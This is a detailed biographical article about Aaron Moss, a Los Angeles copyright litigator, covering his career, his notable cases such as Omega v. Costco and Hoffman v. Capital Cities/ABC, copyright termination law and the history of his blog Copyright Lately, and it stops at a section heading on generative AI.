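# Aaron Moss: Copyright Litigator and Author of the Blog Copyright Lately

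## Education, law firms and positions held

Aaron J. Moss is a copyright litigator in Los Angeles and a partner at Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp (MSK), a law firm with a large entertainment practice. He also writes *Copyright Lately*, a blog about copyright disputes. The Library of Congress selected the blog for its web archive. Until March 2025 he was a partner at another Los Angeles firm, Greenberg Glusker, where he ran the litigation department.

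People outside the law mostly come across him in the news. The press list in MSK's profile of him, *Aaron J. Moss*, includes a December 2022 *New York Times* article about the coming end of copyright in an early Disney creation and a May 2024 podcast on whether Scarlett Johansson had a case against OpenAI. Reporters sometimes turn to his blog too. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office released an unfinished "pre-publication" version of its report on generative AI one day before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed. WIRED drew on *Copyright Lately* to explain why the timing and format had puzzled lawyers, according to MSK's *Aaron Moss Mentioned in WIRED and Deadline* (2025).

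When a little-known author accused Taylor Swift of stealing a book design, Moss told Billboard that nobody can own the idea of mixing words and pictures to record one's memories. Otherwise, he said, "this person might as well sue anyone who's ever written a diary". His former firm, Greenberg Glusker, reprinted the remark in *Taylor Swift Accused of Stealing 'Lover' Book Design From Little-Known Author* (2022).

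### What a copyright litigator does

A copyright litigator brings and defends lawsuits alleging that someone used a film, book, song or game without permission. The defendant may argue that they took nothing the law protects, or that the law allowed the copying. Much of the litigation happens before any trial. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case at the outset, arguing that the plaintiff would lose even if every alleged fact were true. A plaintiff can ask for an injunction, an order to stop a release or sale while the case continues. Later, either side can seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the facts that matter are not in real dispute. Moss's published case list includes many such outcomes, along with settlements and appeals, but no jury verdicts.

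MSK describes Moss's clients as "owners and users of creative content", including film and television studios, production companies, digital platforms and video game publishers. This is relevant to readers of his blog because many of the companies whose disputes he writes about are the kind that hire him.

Some of Moss's work takes place outside court. He carries out clearance reviews before publication, assessing the legal risks in a work so that the client can avoid a lawsuit. Clearance means getting permission, where the law requires it, for protected items that appear in a film, programme or advertisement. He also traces chains of title, the sequence of transfers through which a company came to own a work, and advises on copyright termination, the statutory right of authors or their heirs to take back, after a fixed number of years, copyrights they signed away.

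Four terms come up constantly in his cases and on the blog.

**Fair use** is the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original (Ohio State University Libraries, *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update*, 2026). A reviewer who quotes a paragraph of a novel to criticise it has a good claim to fair use, unlike someone who posts the whole novel online.

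**Transformative use** gives the copied material a new purpose or character, and so weighs towards fair use. In June 2025, a federal court found in a case against the AI company Anthropic that training large language models on legitimately acquired books could qualify. Moss discussed the case with reporters, according to MSK's *Aaron Moss Quoted in Bloomberg Law and The Los Angeles Times* (2025). The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince focused on the purpose of the copying, but Debevoise & Plimpton's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), a law firm's annual review, finds that rulings since then give "no clear-cut answer yet" on what counts as transformative. The firm's lawyers also think the decision has started to make the first factor, the purpose of the use, harder to separate from the fourth, its effect on the market.

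**Substantial similarity** is the test of whether one work took enough of another's protected expression, which does not include ideas, to infringe it. A New York federal judge found that the reality show *FBoy Island* was not substantially similar to a show idea that a producer had been pitching, and awarded HBO and others more than $105,000 in fees and costs, according to Law360's *Warner Bros., HBO Win $105K Atty Fees For 'FBoy' IP Defense*.

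**The right of publicity** is a person's right under state law to control commercial use of their name, image or voice. The person holds this right even if someone else owns the copyright in the photograph or recording. Moss relied on it for the R&B group Bloodstone after a beer commercial used its members' voices without permission.

### Education and admission to the bar

Moss earned a B.A. summa cum laude from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1994 and a J.D. magna cum laude from Harvard Law School in 1997. He joined the California bar on 2 December 1997.

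These are the best-documented facts about him. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, lists his admission date, Harvard as his law school, an active licence and no public record of discipline in *Aaron Joseph Moss # 190625*. Martindale-Hubbell's *Aaron Joseph Moss*, an entry in a long-running directory of lawyers, lists the same two universities and the same years. The evidence for his honours comes from his two firms. MSK publishes them now, and Greenberg Glusker's *Aaron Moss Named to Variety's Legal Impact Report for 2014* (2014) included them eleven years before he moved. Both firms presumably got them from Moss, but there is little reason to doubt them, because a false claim to Latin honours is easy to expose and would be ruinous for a trial lawyer.

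State bar admission alone does not let a lawyer appear in every federal court. MSK also lists Moss's admissions to the four federal district courts in California, the Ninth, Second and Federal Circuit courts of appeals, and the US Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit covers California and the Second covers New York, so together they hear many of the country's entertainment disputes.

### Greenberg Glusker

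None of the firm profiles, press releases or directory entries gives the year Moss joined Greenberg Glusker or shows whether he worked elsewhere first.

Moss may well have spent his whole career up to 2025 at Greenberg Glusker, the only earlier employer on his MSK profile. When MSK announced his arrival that year, it credited him with "nearly three decades" of experience, which fits a count from 1997 with no long break. His case list includes work on the team that defeated an attempt to block the release of *Amistad*, a DreamWorks film that opened in December 1997, the month of his admission. He was therefore doing entertainment litigation almost from his first day as a lawyer, and possibly a little before it. The list identifies such cases only as work from before MSK, without naming the firm. It would also be ordinary for a senior partner's profile to leave out a first job as an associate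 or a year as a judge's clerk.

According to MSK, Moss chaired Greenberg Glusker's litigation department "for over twelve years" before he moved in March 2025, so he must have taken the post by early 2013. But when Variety put him on its annual list of leading entertainment lawyers in April 2014, Greenberg Glusker's release called him "a partner in the Intellectual Property Group" and did not mention the chairmanship. The omission is a bit odd, because the release did mention his committee seat at the county bar association and his place on an advisory board. The news was an entertainment ranking, so the firm may have wanted to focus on its entertainment lawyers, of whom Moss was the fifth to make Variety's list.

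Greenberg Glusker was using the title of chair for Moss by April 2021, in *Partner Aaron Moss Named to Daily Journal "Top Intellectual Property Lawyers 2021" List* (2021), and used it again in August 2022. This is solid evidence that he held the position for years. The figure of twelve years comes only from MSK. It is probably right, since Moss would know and his former partners could object, but no dated document from the early years confirms it.

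He also published articles on the law in this period, well before he started the blog. The oldest piece in MSK's selection is a March 2006 article in *Los Angeles Lawyer* on implied contracts, the legal basis on which writers sue when a studio uses an idea they pitched. His 2012 article in a Harvard law journal covered copyright termination, which he has written about many times since.

### The move to MSK

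On 17 March 2025, MSK announced in *Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp Expands Entertainment IP Litigation Practice in LA* (2025) that Moss had joined as the head of a three-lawyer team. Two colleagues from Greenberg Glusker came with him: Josh Geller, a partner who had earlier been a litigator at Irell & Manella, and Hannah Shepherd, who joined as an associate. In the version of the announcement it sent to the press, MSK described itself as a firm of more than 130 lawyers, founded in 1908, with offices in Los Angeles, New York and Washington.

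In the release, Moss called MSK "the ideal home to expand our practice", a conventional remark for such an announcement. Neither he nor either firm gave a more specific reason for the change. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper that covers California's courts, reported the news the next day in *MSK expands Entertainment practice with top IP litigators* (2025). The article attributed the news to the firm and used the same statement from Moss, so it confirms the date but is hardly an independent account.

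Some directories are out of date. Law360's *Aaron J. Moss (Los Angeles, CA)*, a page that collects his court cases, still lists him at Greenberg Glusker, likely because its newest cases date from 4 November 2024, four months before the announcement. Primerus' *Aaron Moss*, a profile on the site of an association of law firms, is even older and lists him as co-chair of Greenberg Glusker's Coronavirus Task Force. Neither page offers any evidence that he went back, and the dated announcement from the firm that hired him is stronger evidence than either.

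Moss appears to still be at MSK in late 2026, and every current source lists him there. The State Bar gives MSK's Century City office as his address, on a page with links to the July 2026 bar examination. The latest items on his MSK profile are a conference on 19 March 2026 and a blog post of 22 March. Best Lawyers' *Aaron J. Moss* lists MSK as his "current firm", and the page sits among announcements of that publisher's 2027 awards, which puts it around the middle of 2026 or later. None of these sources is a dated statement from the last few weeks, so they could have missed a very recent departure, though there is no sign of one.

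### Offices, rankings and the firm's praise

Moss is a past president of the Los Angeles Copyright Society. MSK does not date his presidency, but it most likely came after Greenberg Glusker's 2014 release, which mentions only his service on the society's board. In January of at least two years, he gave the society's members a talk on the year in copyright, under a title taken from his blog. He has also served on the executive committee of the Los Angeles County Bar Association's entertainment and intellectual property section.

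Chambers' *Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp LLP* ranks Moss in Band 2 for media and entertainment litigation in California. Best Lawyers has recognised him since 2018, and The Hollywood Reporter named him one of its 100 "Power Lawyers" six times from 2014 to 2021.

Rankings like these mostly measure a lawyer's standing among other lawyers. Best Lawyers surveys practitioners in the same region and field, and Martindale-Hubbell bases its top rating for Moss on 18 peer reviews. Such reviews have some value because opponents and colleagues see work that the public never does, but they don't show how often he wins, much less whether his reading of copyright law is correct.

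The praise in the profiles deserves even less weight, because its purpose is advertising. MSK calls Moss "one of the preeminent intellectual property litigators in his field". The Primerus profile, written while he was at Greenberg Glusker, uses exactly the same phrase, so it would be a mistake to count the two as separate opinions. The profiles are dependable for degrees, dates and posts, which can be checked and mostly agree with the State Bar and the directories.

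The same caution applies to the representative matters, the cases that a law firm chooses to list on a lawyer's profile. MSK lists 41 for Moss, and 37 have an asterisk, which marks work he did before joining the firm. Many are listed as wins or favourable settlements. Others, including a copyright termination dispute between the Ray Charles Foundation and the singer's children, are listed without a result, and none is listed as a defeat. Anyone who has litigated for almost thirty years will have lost some cases, so the outcomes missing from the list have to come from the courts.

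## Cases and clients, checked against court records

Court opinions supply some of those missing results. An opinion usually begins by listing the lawyers for each side, and courts often mark who argued in person. The rulings in the five cases below mostly support MSK's profile of Moss, with two large exceptions. Costco did not win in the US Supreme Court, and Dustin Hoffman lost his case on appeal.

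### Omega v. Costco

In 2004 the discount retailer Costco bought 117 Omega Seamaster watches from a New York company and sold 43 to its members in California for $1,299 each, below the suggested price of $1,995. The watches were genuine, but Omega had sold them to distributors overseas. They reached Costco through the "gray market", in which traders buy branded goods where they are cheap and import them without the maker's approval.

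Omega sued for copyright infringement. Copyright does not generally protect useful objects such as watches, so Omega relied on a globe engraved on the underside of each one. Judge Wardlaw wrote in a separate opinion in *Omega S.A. v. Costco Wholesale Corp* (2015) that the engraving was an eighth of an inch across. Authorised dealers had been complaining to Omega's US distributor about cheap imports, and the distributor's legal department devised a plan to use copyright against them. The distributor's president agreed under questioning that stopping unauthorised retailers was the "whole purpose" of the design.

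Costco's defence was the first sale doctrine. Once a copyright owner has sold a lawful copy, the buyer may resell it or give it away without permission, which is why second-hand bookshops are legal. The owner keeps the right to make new copies.

It was unclear whether the first sale doctrine covered watches bought abroad, because the US statute applies it only to copies "lawfully made under this title", meaning under US copyright law. Omega argued that an engraving made in Switzerland did not qualify. It could also point to another section of the statute, which forbids importing copies acquired abroad without the copyright owner's authority. If the doctrine covered foreign-made copies too, that ban would rarely apply. But Omega's reading gave owners more control over goods made abroad than over goods made in America. The Ninth Circuit had softened this result in an earlier case by allowing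 the defence once the owner had authorised a sale inside the United States, but Omega had not authorised one.

The trial judge, Terry Hatter, ruled for Costco without explaining why and awarded it $373,003.80 in legal fees. The Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling in September 2008. In *Omega S.A. v. Costco Wholesale Corporation*, Judge Smith (2008) reasoned that calling a Swiss engraving lawful under the American statute would apply US law to conduct abroad, which Congress had not clearly authorised. Costco relied on a 1998 Supreme Court decision that allowed the defence for goods made in the United States, exported and then brought back. Smith held that this decision did not change the rule for foreign-made goods.

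The two lawyers listed for Costco in that appeal are Moss, named first, and his colleague Norman Levine. Costco might have defeated the import claim by arguing that it had not imported the watches itself, but Smith found that it had waived this argument by leaving it out of its opening brief. The omission probably didn't decide the appeal, because the court still had to rule on Omega's separate claim over distribution.

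Costco then took the case to the Supreme Court, where Roy Englert argued for it. Moss was one of three other lawyers on the briefs, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Omega, S. A* (2010). The justices split 4–4. Justice Elena Kagan sat out because she had submitted a brief in the case as U.S. Solicitor General, according to the law firm MWZB's *U.S. Supreme Court Splits on Application of Copyright Act's First Sale Doctrine* (2010). The tie left the lower court's ruling for Omega in place. The order "establishes no precedent", according to SCOTUSblog's *Costco v. Omega*.

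MSK nevertheless says that Moss "prevailed" for Costco "including in the United States Supreme Court". That is wrong.

When the case went back to Hatter, he ruled for Costco on a different ground, copyright misuse. This defence stops an owner from using a copyright to control something it does not cover, in this case the trade in watches. He also awarded Costco $396,844.17 in fees. While Omega's appeal was under way, the Supreme Court held in *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013) that the first sale doctrine covers copies lawfully made abroad. The Ninth Circuit upheld Costco's victory in January 2015. Judge Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, relied on *Kirtsaeng*, while Wardlaw would have relied on copyright misuse. Bruce Keller of Debevoise & Plimpton argued the appeal for Costco, and Levine and Moss were also listed as counsel.

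Read charitably, MSK's wording could mean that the Supreme Court eventually adopted Costco's position in a different case. Moss's older profile on the Primerus site correctly states that the Court "deadlocked 4-4" and that *Kirtsaeng* paved the way for the 2015 ruling. Someone may have introduced the error when shortening the entry.

Both profiles also call the dispute a "case of first impression", meaning one that raises a question no court has decided. The description fits the misuse argument, which Wardlaw called novel, but it fits the first sale argument less well, because the Ninth Circuit had already rejected that defence twice on what Smith called "indistinguishable facts".

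### Dustin Hoffman's altered photograph

In March 1997, *Los Angeles Magazine* ran a feature that used computers to dress film stars in that spring's fashions. One of its sixteen pictures came from *Tootsie*, in which Hoffman plays an actor who disguises himself as a woman. Without asking Hoffman's permission, the magazine put his head on the body of a male model in a silk evening gown. Hoffman sued, relying mainly on his right of publicity.

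Hoffman won at trial in January 1999. Moss, then at Greenberg Glusker, represented him alongside Charles Shephard, according to Judge Tevrizian's decision in *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc.* (1999). Moss had been a member of the bar for 13 months. Tevrizian decided the case without a jury and awarded Hoffman $1.5 million in compensatory damages, another $1.5 million in punitive damages, and $269,528.50 in legal fees.

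In July 2001 the Ninth Circuit reversed the entire award and ordered judgment for the magazine. Judge Boochever (2001), in *Dustin Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC, Incorporated*, held that the feature was not an advertisement, because it mixed fashion photography with humour and comment on old films, and there was no evidence that the designers had paid to be in it. The First Amendment therefore protected it fully. As a public figure, Hoffman had to show "actual malice", meaning that the magazine knew it would mislead readers into thinking the body was his, or recklessly ignored the risk. The judges found no clear and convincing evidence of this, since the magazine had repeatedly described the pictures as digital creations and most of the stars in them were dead.

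Lawyers disagreed about the ruling at the time. Stephen Barnett, a law professor at Berkeley, called it "a great victory for the media" in the Los Angeles Times' *Use of Altered Celebrity Photo OK, Court Says* (2001). J. Thomas McCarthy, an intellectual property specialist at the University of San Francisco, thought Tevrizian had been right because the picture was essentially a clothing advertisement.

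MSK calls the case a "landmark right of publicity suit" without giving the result. The description may well be fair, but the case became a landmark because Hoffman lost on appeal. Shephard is the only lawyer listed for Hoffman on the appeal, so the court records connect Moss only with the trial win.

### Nexon v. Ironmace

Moss's win for the Korean game developer Ironmace was about where a lawsuit should take place. Nexon, a larger Korean company, accused two former employees of taking its work to make Ironmace's game *Dark and Darker*. Ironmace was testing the game on a platform run by Valve, which is based in Washington State. Nexon sent Valve a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets copyright owners ask online services to remove infringing material. Valve removed the game, and three weeks later Nexon sued in federal court in Washington.

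A developer can contest a takedown by sending a counter-notice, which must include consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Ironmace gave that consent, then asked the court to dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court dismiss a case that belongs in a foreign court. Nexon had already started a copyright case in Korea, and the district judge agreed that the dispute should stay there.

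Nexon appealed, arguing that Ironmace's consent ruled out sending the case abroad. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Nexon Korea Corporation v. Ironmace Co. Ltd* (2024). The DMCA requires consent only to jurisdiction, the court's power over the defendant. That is separate from venue, which concerns which court should hear the case, and Ironmace had conceded nothing about venue.

MSK calls this a ruling on "an issue of first impression". The judges cited no earlier decision on the point, but they marked the ruling as unpublished and not precedent, so other courts are free to disagree. MSK also says that Moss "successfully defended" Ironmace against infringement claims, which is a little generous because the US courts never decided whether Ironmace had copied anything.

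The appeal ruling does not list counsel. Greenberg Glusker (2023) credited Moss, Josh Geller and Emily Avazian with the win at the earlier stage. In the same announcement, Moss called Nexon's lawsuit a "bullying approach to litigation".

### Two cases for Barstool Sports

Moss argued two appeals for Barstool Sports, a sports and comedy company known for crude humour, and won both. MSK describes each accurately.

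The first began when Joseph Curtatone, the mayor of Somerville, Massachusetts, criticised a local hockey team for its association with Barstool. Kirk Minihane of Barstool phoned the mayor while pretending to be a *Boston Globe* reporter. He asked to record the interview, and Curtatone agreed. Barstool posted the recording on its blog. Curtatone sued under the state's wiretap law, which forbids secret recording, and argued that he could not consent without knowing the caller's real identity.

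The state's highest court disagreed in June 2021. *Curtatone v. Barstool Sports, Inc.* (Gaziano, 2021) held that the law covers recordings that are themselves hidden. Curtatone knew throughout the call that someone was recording him, so Minihane's lie about his identity made no difference.

In the second case, the actor and comedian Michael Rapaport sued for defamation over more than 75 comments, some of which called him a racist and a fraud. Barstool had hired him in 2017 and fired him after he insulted its fans, and the two sides had traded abuse online. Under New York law, an opinion, however offensive, cannot be defamatory unless it implies undisclosed facts, in which case the audience may assume that the speaker knows something damaging.

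In *Rapaport v. Barstool Sports Inc* (2024), the Second Circuit found that no reasonable person would have taken the comments by Barstool's staff as factual claims. The staff made them during an obvious feud, in exaggerated and vulgar language, and some came in a rap video full of doctored pictures. The judges stressed that they had weighed the whole context and that posting something online does not by itself protect a false accusation. Their ruling was a summary order, which sets no precedent. Moss told Courthouse News that the dispute was "the internet's version of a schoolyard brawl".

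### What the case list leaves out

Law360 has 54 entries under Moss's name at Greenberg Glusker. One of the newest, the 2022 New York copyright case *Barsch v. Onda Beauty*, is not among MSK's 41 representative matters. The two totals are hard to compare because Law360 lists at least one dispute twice and several of MSK's entries concern advice that never led to a lawsuit.

The older Primerus profile sometimes gives more detail than MSK's. Primerus reports that the Ray Charles Foundation's termination dispute ended in a settlement. MSK writes that Moss's defence of the game publisher Ubisoft ended in "dismissal of case at the pleading stage", which could suggest that a judge dismissed the case. According to Primerus, the novelist who had sued over *Assassin's Creed* dropped the case himself.

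### Clients and AI lawsuits

Moss has represented both copyright owners and companies accused of copying. According to MSK, the owners include Toho (the Japanese company behind Godzilla), the toymaker Mattel, and the estates of J.R.R. Tolkien and Rod Serling. He defended NBCUniversal against a writer who claimed that *Bee Movie* infringed his unproduced screenplay. His clients also include many studios and broadcasters, such as DreamWorks Animation, Fox Corporation, Univision and Discovery, and many game publishers, such as Riot Games, Ubisoft and Gameloft.

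His clients' interests sometimes conflict. The Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body, filed a brief supporting Omega when he worked for Costco. In copyright termination disputes, though, his listed clients are consistently the companies and institutions that hold the rights, against authors' heirs who want them back.

Some of these clients have sued AI companies. In September 2025, Warner Bros. Entertainment, DC Comics and three related companies sued the image generator Midjourney for copyright infringement, as set out in Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025). Disney and Universal, which belongs to the same group as NBCUniversal, had brought a similar case in June over characters including Darth Vader and Shrek, according to Cyprus Mail's *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters* (2025). Disney and Universal also sued MiniMax, a Chinese AI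 startup.

Moss does not appear to represent anyone in these suits. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that another law firm, Jenner & Block, filed all three. MSK lists no AI lawsuit among his matters.

He does have a continuing tie to one of the plaintiffs. MSK lists Warner Bros. Discovery as a current client in a trademark dispute over the title of a television series, *Ugliest House in America*, and he defended Discovery or its affiliates in several earlier cases. Readers of his comments on Midjourney should know about this professional interest, because a company that pays him would benefit if Midjourney lost. MSK also says that he advises clients on AI legal issues but does not name them, so he may have other interests that are not public.

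## How Copyright Lately began and what it covered first

Moss most likely started *Copyright Lately* in July 2020, when he was still at Greenberg Glusker. The earliest post on MSK's list of his publications dates from 27 July that year. The list is selective, so there could be an older post, but probably not a much older one, because the list includes eleven posts from the four months beginning that day and none from before. In April 2021, Greenberg Glusker reported in a release about a Daily Journal award that the newspaper had noted his "recent blog launch". The firm's release about the same award a year earlier, *Partner Aaron Moss Named to Daily Journal "Top Intellectual Property Lawyers 2020" List* (2020), does not mention a blog. This fits a summer launch but is weak evidence by itself, because the release is so short.

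The firm biographies and press releases that mention the blog don't include Moss's reasons for starting it. Neither do the notes to The Music Law Beat's *Music Copyright Litigation with Peter Anderson and Aaron Moss*, a bar association podcast that introduced him as the blog's author.

By then he had been explaining copyright for years. In 2008 he published an article in *The Licensing Journal* on a case that set copyright against the right of publicity. JAMS (2011), a company that provides mediators and arbitrators, had him on a panel about copyright and idea theft with another litigator and a film executive. In Greenberg Glusker's *The Secret World of Copyright*, a post from about 2012, a colleague recalled a point Moss had made in 2010 about the golfer Tiger Woods. Woods might have been able to use copyright to stop websites reposting his alleged sexual text messages, but only if he admitted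 to writing them. Moss may well have made the point on *Law Law Land*, a jokey blog that Greenberg Glusker used to run, though the colleague does not quite say so.

*Copyright Lately* belonged to Moss, not to his firm. Greenberg Glusker's *Partner Aaron Moss Named to Daily Journal "Top Intellectual Property Lawyers 2022" List* calls him its "writer and publisher". He kept the blog when he moved to MSK, which lists one post from the day before it announced his arrival and another from three weeks later.

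### The first two years

MSK lists 19 posts from the blog's first two years. The first, "The Ninth Circuit's Quest to Bring Substantial Similarity Claims Back From the Dead", was about a problem Moss knew from his own practice. The Ninth Circuit tests for substantial similarity in two steps. A judge first compares specific elements such as plot, dialogue and characters, leaving out whatever copyright does not protect. If the claim survives, a jury decides whether an ordinary audience would find the two works similar overall. A studio that wants to avoid a trial therefore has to win at the first step, as Moss did for NBCUniversal over *Bee Movie*. Two weeks after the first post, he called the court's approach "head-scratching" in the title of another.

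Other posts answered practical questions, such as whether it is legal to film buildings in public and whether a website may embed a public Instagram photograph. Embedding means adding a line of code that makes the reader's browser fetch the picture from Instagram, so the website never stores a copy. In 2020, it was unsettled whether the website still needed the photographer's permission. Moss had already discussed a ruling on Instagram photographs that May, in a webinar that Greenberg Glusker (2020) advertised to other lawyers. The webinar also covered basketball players' tattoos in a video game. Tattoos first appear in the blog's listed titles in October 2022, when Moss called a tattoo artist's win at trial "a loss for bodily autonomy, free speech". His first listed post on AI artwork came three weeks later.

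Moss's post on *Google v. Oracle* is dated 6 April 2021, the day after the Supreme Court ruled that Google had made fair use of Oracle's code in its Android phone software. He also wrote about chess, a lawsuit between the singers Tracy Chapman and Nicki Minaj, and a claim by Arthur Conan Doyle's estate over a film about Sherlock Holmes's sister, which he called "the Case of the Overreaching Copyright Owner". Several of the early titles favour the person accused of copying, which is a little surprising because Moss has spent years as a lawyer protecting the rights to Godzilla.

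Some of the blog's regular features may have come later. The two listed editions of its round-up, "What's Up With Copyright Lately?", are both from 2025, as are the first listed posts plainly about the public domain, the works that copyright no longer protects. The closest early title is that of an April 2021 post on the American rights in foreign works, which Moss described as possibly "the 7th Circle of Copyright Hell". The list is selective, so there could be earlier examples of both.

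In November 2021, Moss wrote a post about the film company Miramax's lawsuit against the director Quentin Tarantino. Tarantino planned to sell seven NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership of an item, based on scans of his handwritten script for *Pulp Fiction*. The Illusion of More's *Taking a Cue from Aaron Moss, Further Thoughts about Miramax v. Tarantino* quotes Moss's view that the case was "barely a dispute about copyrights", though the press treated it as the first big copyright fight over NFTs. Tarantino had kept certain publication rights in his contract with Miramax, and the real question was whether they included selling scans of the script. Greenberg Glusker's *Miramax, Tarantino and a Fight Over Bright Shiny Objects* (2021) reprints Moss's description of NFTs as the "bright shiny object" that had drawn everyone's attention.

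### Taking back a copyright after 35 years

Three of the 19 early titles mention copyright termination, more than any other legal doctrine. Moss had written about it at length in the *Harvard Journal of Sports and Entertainment Law* with Kenneth Basin, then an associate at his firm. In *Copyright Termination and Loan-Out Corporations*, Moss and Basin (2012) explain that Congress created the termination right because authors usually have to sell a work before anyone knows what it is worth, which weakens their bargaining position.

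An earlier attempt to help authors had failed. The 1909 copyright statute protected a work for 28 years and allowed a renewal for 28 more, so that an author who had sold a hit cheaply could take it back for the second term. Publishers responded by making authors sign away both terms at once, and the Supreme Court allowed it. When Congress rewrote the statute in 1976, it therefore let authors terminate a grant "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary". Moss and Basin note that courts have still suggested that the two sides can sometimes get around the right by contract.

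Suppose a screenwriter wrote a script on her own and signed the film rights over to a studio on 1 June 1990. For grants made since 1978, an author can take the rights back during a five-year period that begins 35 years after signing, so she can choose any date between 1 June 2025 and 1 June 2030. She must give the studio written notice two to ten years before that date and record a copy with the Copyright Office before then. To get her rights back on the first possible day, she had to serve notice between June 2015 and June 2023. If she had done nothing by December 2026, she could still serve notice then and recover the rights in December 2028, but it would be too late to serve notice after the start of June 2028.

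If the grant covers the right to publish the work, the five years instead begin 35 years after publication or 40 years after signing, whichever comes first. For a novel sold in June 1990 and published in June 1992, they begin in June 2027. Lawyers still argue about which grants "cover the right of publication". This was one of the questions for a panel that Moss moderated in February 2022, according to Greenberg Glusker's *The Copyright Society of the U.S.A*.

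After termination, the studio could go on showing and selling any film it had already made from the screenwriter's script, but it would need her permission to make a new one. That permission can be worth a great deal if the film has become a franchise.

The right to undo a copyright grant does not apply to works made for hire. If an employee writes a script as part of her job, the law treats her employer as the author from the start. The same is true of some works that a studio specially commissions. The writer never owned the copyright, so she has no grant to undo.

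### How a loan-out can defeat the right

Many successful artists work through a loan-out corporation, a company that the artist owns and works for, and that agrees to supply the artist to a studio. This can lower the artist's taxes and protect personal assets. An appeals court overturned an $8 million judgment against the actress Kim Basinger because the verdict had held her "and/or" her loan-out liable, without deciding which.

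The danger is that the contract between the artist and the company typically makes everything the artist creates a work made for hire. If the screenwriter had written her script in 1990 under a contract like that, her company would count as its author and she would have nothing to terminate in 2025. Moss and Basin find it ironic that after Congress stopped studios from taking the termination right away from artists, artists gave it up in contracts with their own companies.

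She could argue that the company was never her employer, but the tax cases in the article suggest that would be hard. Tax officials made much the same argument against the loan-outs of two professional hockey players, but in 1991 a federal appeals court accepted that the players were employees of their own companies. One judge dissented because he thought it "fanciful" that the coach gave orders to the players as company officers, who then passed the orders on to themselves as employees.

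The US Tax Court later ruled against the basketball player Allen Leavell because his team and the league actually controlled his work. But a ruling like Leavell's might not help the screenwriter. If the studio was her real employer, the script could be a work made for hire for the studio, and she would still lose. She would also have to explain why she had treated the company as genuine on her tax returns. Moss and Basin concluded that challenges of this kind "will be difficult". They then considered amending the statute and drafting better contracts, including ones in which the artist expressly keeps the termination right.

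In some loan-out contracts, the artist assigns the copyright to the company instead of relying on work for hire. The screenwriter would then still be the author, but the statute covers only grants that the author made, and her company signed the deal with the studio.

The singer John Waite and other musicians sued Universal Music on behalf of artists who wanted their recordings back. On 31 March 2020, a federal court in New York let the case go ahead but held that loan-out companies cannot terminate assignments of artists' copyrights (*Waite v. UMG Recordings, Inc*, U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 2020; Soocher, *Bit Parts*, 2020). Moss covered the decision in his May webinar. On 13 October he published "Copyright Termination and Loan-Out Corporations, Revisited" on the blog, very likely because of the ruling. The judge had ruled against artists on a problem that he and Basin had warned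 about eight years earlier, although one trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

The law firm AGG calls this result "absurd" in *Closing the Loan-Out Loophole*, because an artist who signs a deal personally keeps the right, while one who makes the same deal through a one-person company loses it for good. AGG has a strong point about the purpose of the law, since using a company doesn't help an artist predict what a new work will be worth. A studio could fairly answer that the artist chose to use the company and benefited from the tax savings.

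The 2012 article treats the loss of the right as a problem to solve, and one part is about finding ways to "rescue" artists. This is to Moss's credit, because he usually represents the rights holders.

Moss has been closer to the studios' position on foreign rights. Lawyers had long assumed that termination affected only American rights, which left studios free to keep using the works abroad. In Greenberg Glusker's *What I'm Hearing* (2022), Moss pointed out that the franchises most worth reclaiming tend to have a large international following. In 2024, a Louisiana court cast doubt on the assumption in *Vetter v. Resnik*. Moss published a piece in April 2025 urging the Fifth Circuit to reverse that ruling, but it did not, and his headline in January 2026 was "Fifth Circuit Expands Copyright Termination Beyond U.S. Borders".

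### Who relies on the blog

MSK says that the Library of Congress chose *Copyright Lately* for its archive of "authoritative and culturally significant websites", and that courts, legal scholars and major news organisations have cited Moss's analysis. Only the last part has good support from elsewhere.

The Library of Congress claim depends on the word of Moss's firm, MSK. The Beverly Hills Bar Association repeats it in a biography of Moss, and the Copyright Society's website uses MSK's wording, but speakers' biographies normally come from the speaker or the firm. The claim is probably true, because it is specific and an outsider could disprove it if it were false. If so, the Library saves copies of the blog for future readers, which is a modest honour but not an endorsement of his legal views. The Library keeps archived material off its website for at least a year, so the newest posts would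 not be there yet.

The claim about courts and scholars is weaker because MSK does not name a judge, a case or an article. Readers can't tell whether a court adopted Moss's reasoning or mentioned a post once in a footnote.

Journalists and other copyright writers use the blog. The Los Angeles Times quoted the Tarantino post in its entertainment newsletter. The Illusion of More, another copyright blog, called *Copyright Lately* "a must-follow for copyright nerds" and built a post around Moss's. That praise is more credible than the firm's because it came from someone who writes about the same subject and had no obvious reason to flatter him.

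Reporters were already calling Moss before he had a blog. MSK lists nine press items from May 2014 to January 2020 and seven from the blog's first two years. This higher rate is only weak evidence that the blog made him better known, because some of the items are about his own cases and the list omits other press items, including the Los Angeles Times newsletter.

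## Writing and comment on generative AI since 2022

Moss published "Using AI Artwork to Avoid Copyright Infringement" on 24 October 2022, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is the earliest post on AI in MSK's list. The next day, The Wall Street Journal published an article on celebrity deepfakes in advertising that MSK lists among his press mentions.

AI became a main subject of the blog only in 2025. Judging by titles, it is the subject of one of the four listed posts from 2022, one of two from 2023, none of three from 2024, nine of 24 from 2025, and two of eight from the first three months of 2026. The list is selective, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Moss was still commenting on AI in 2024, and the firm lists three press articles on AI and copyright from that November alone.

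### The panda poster

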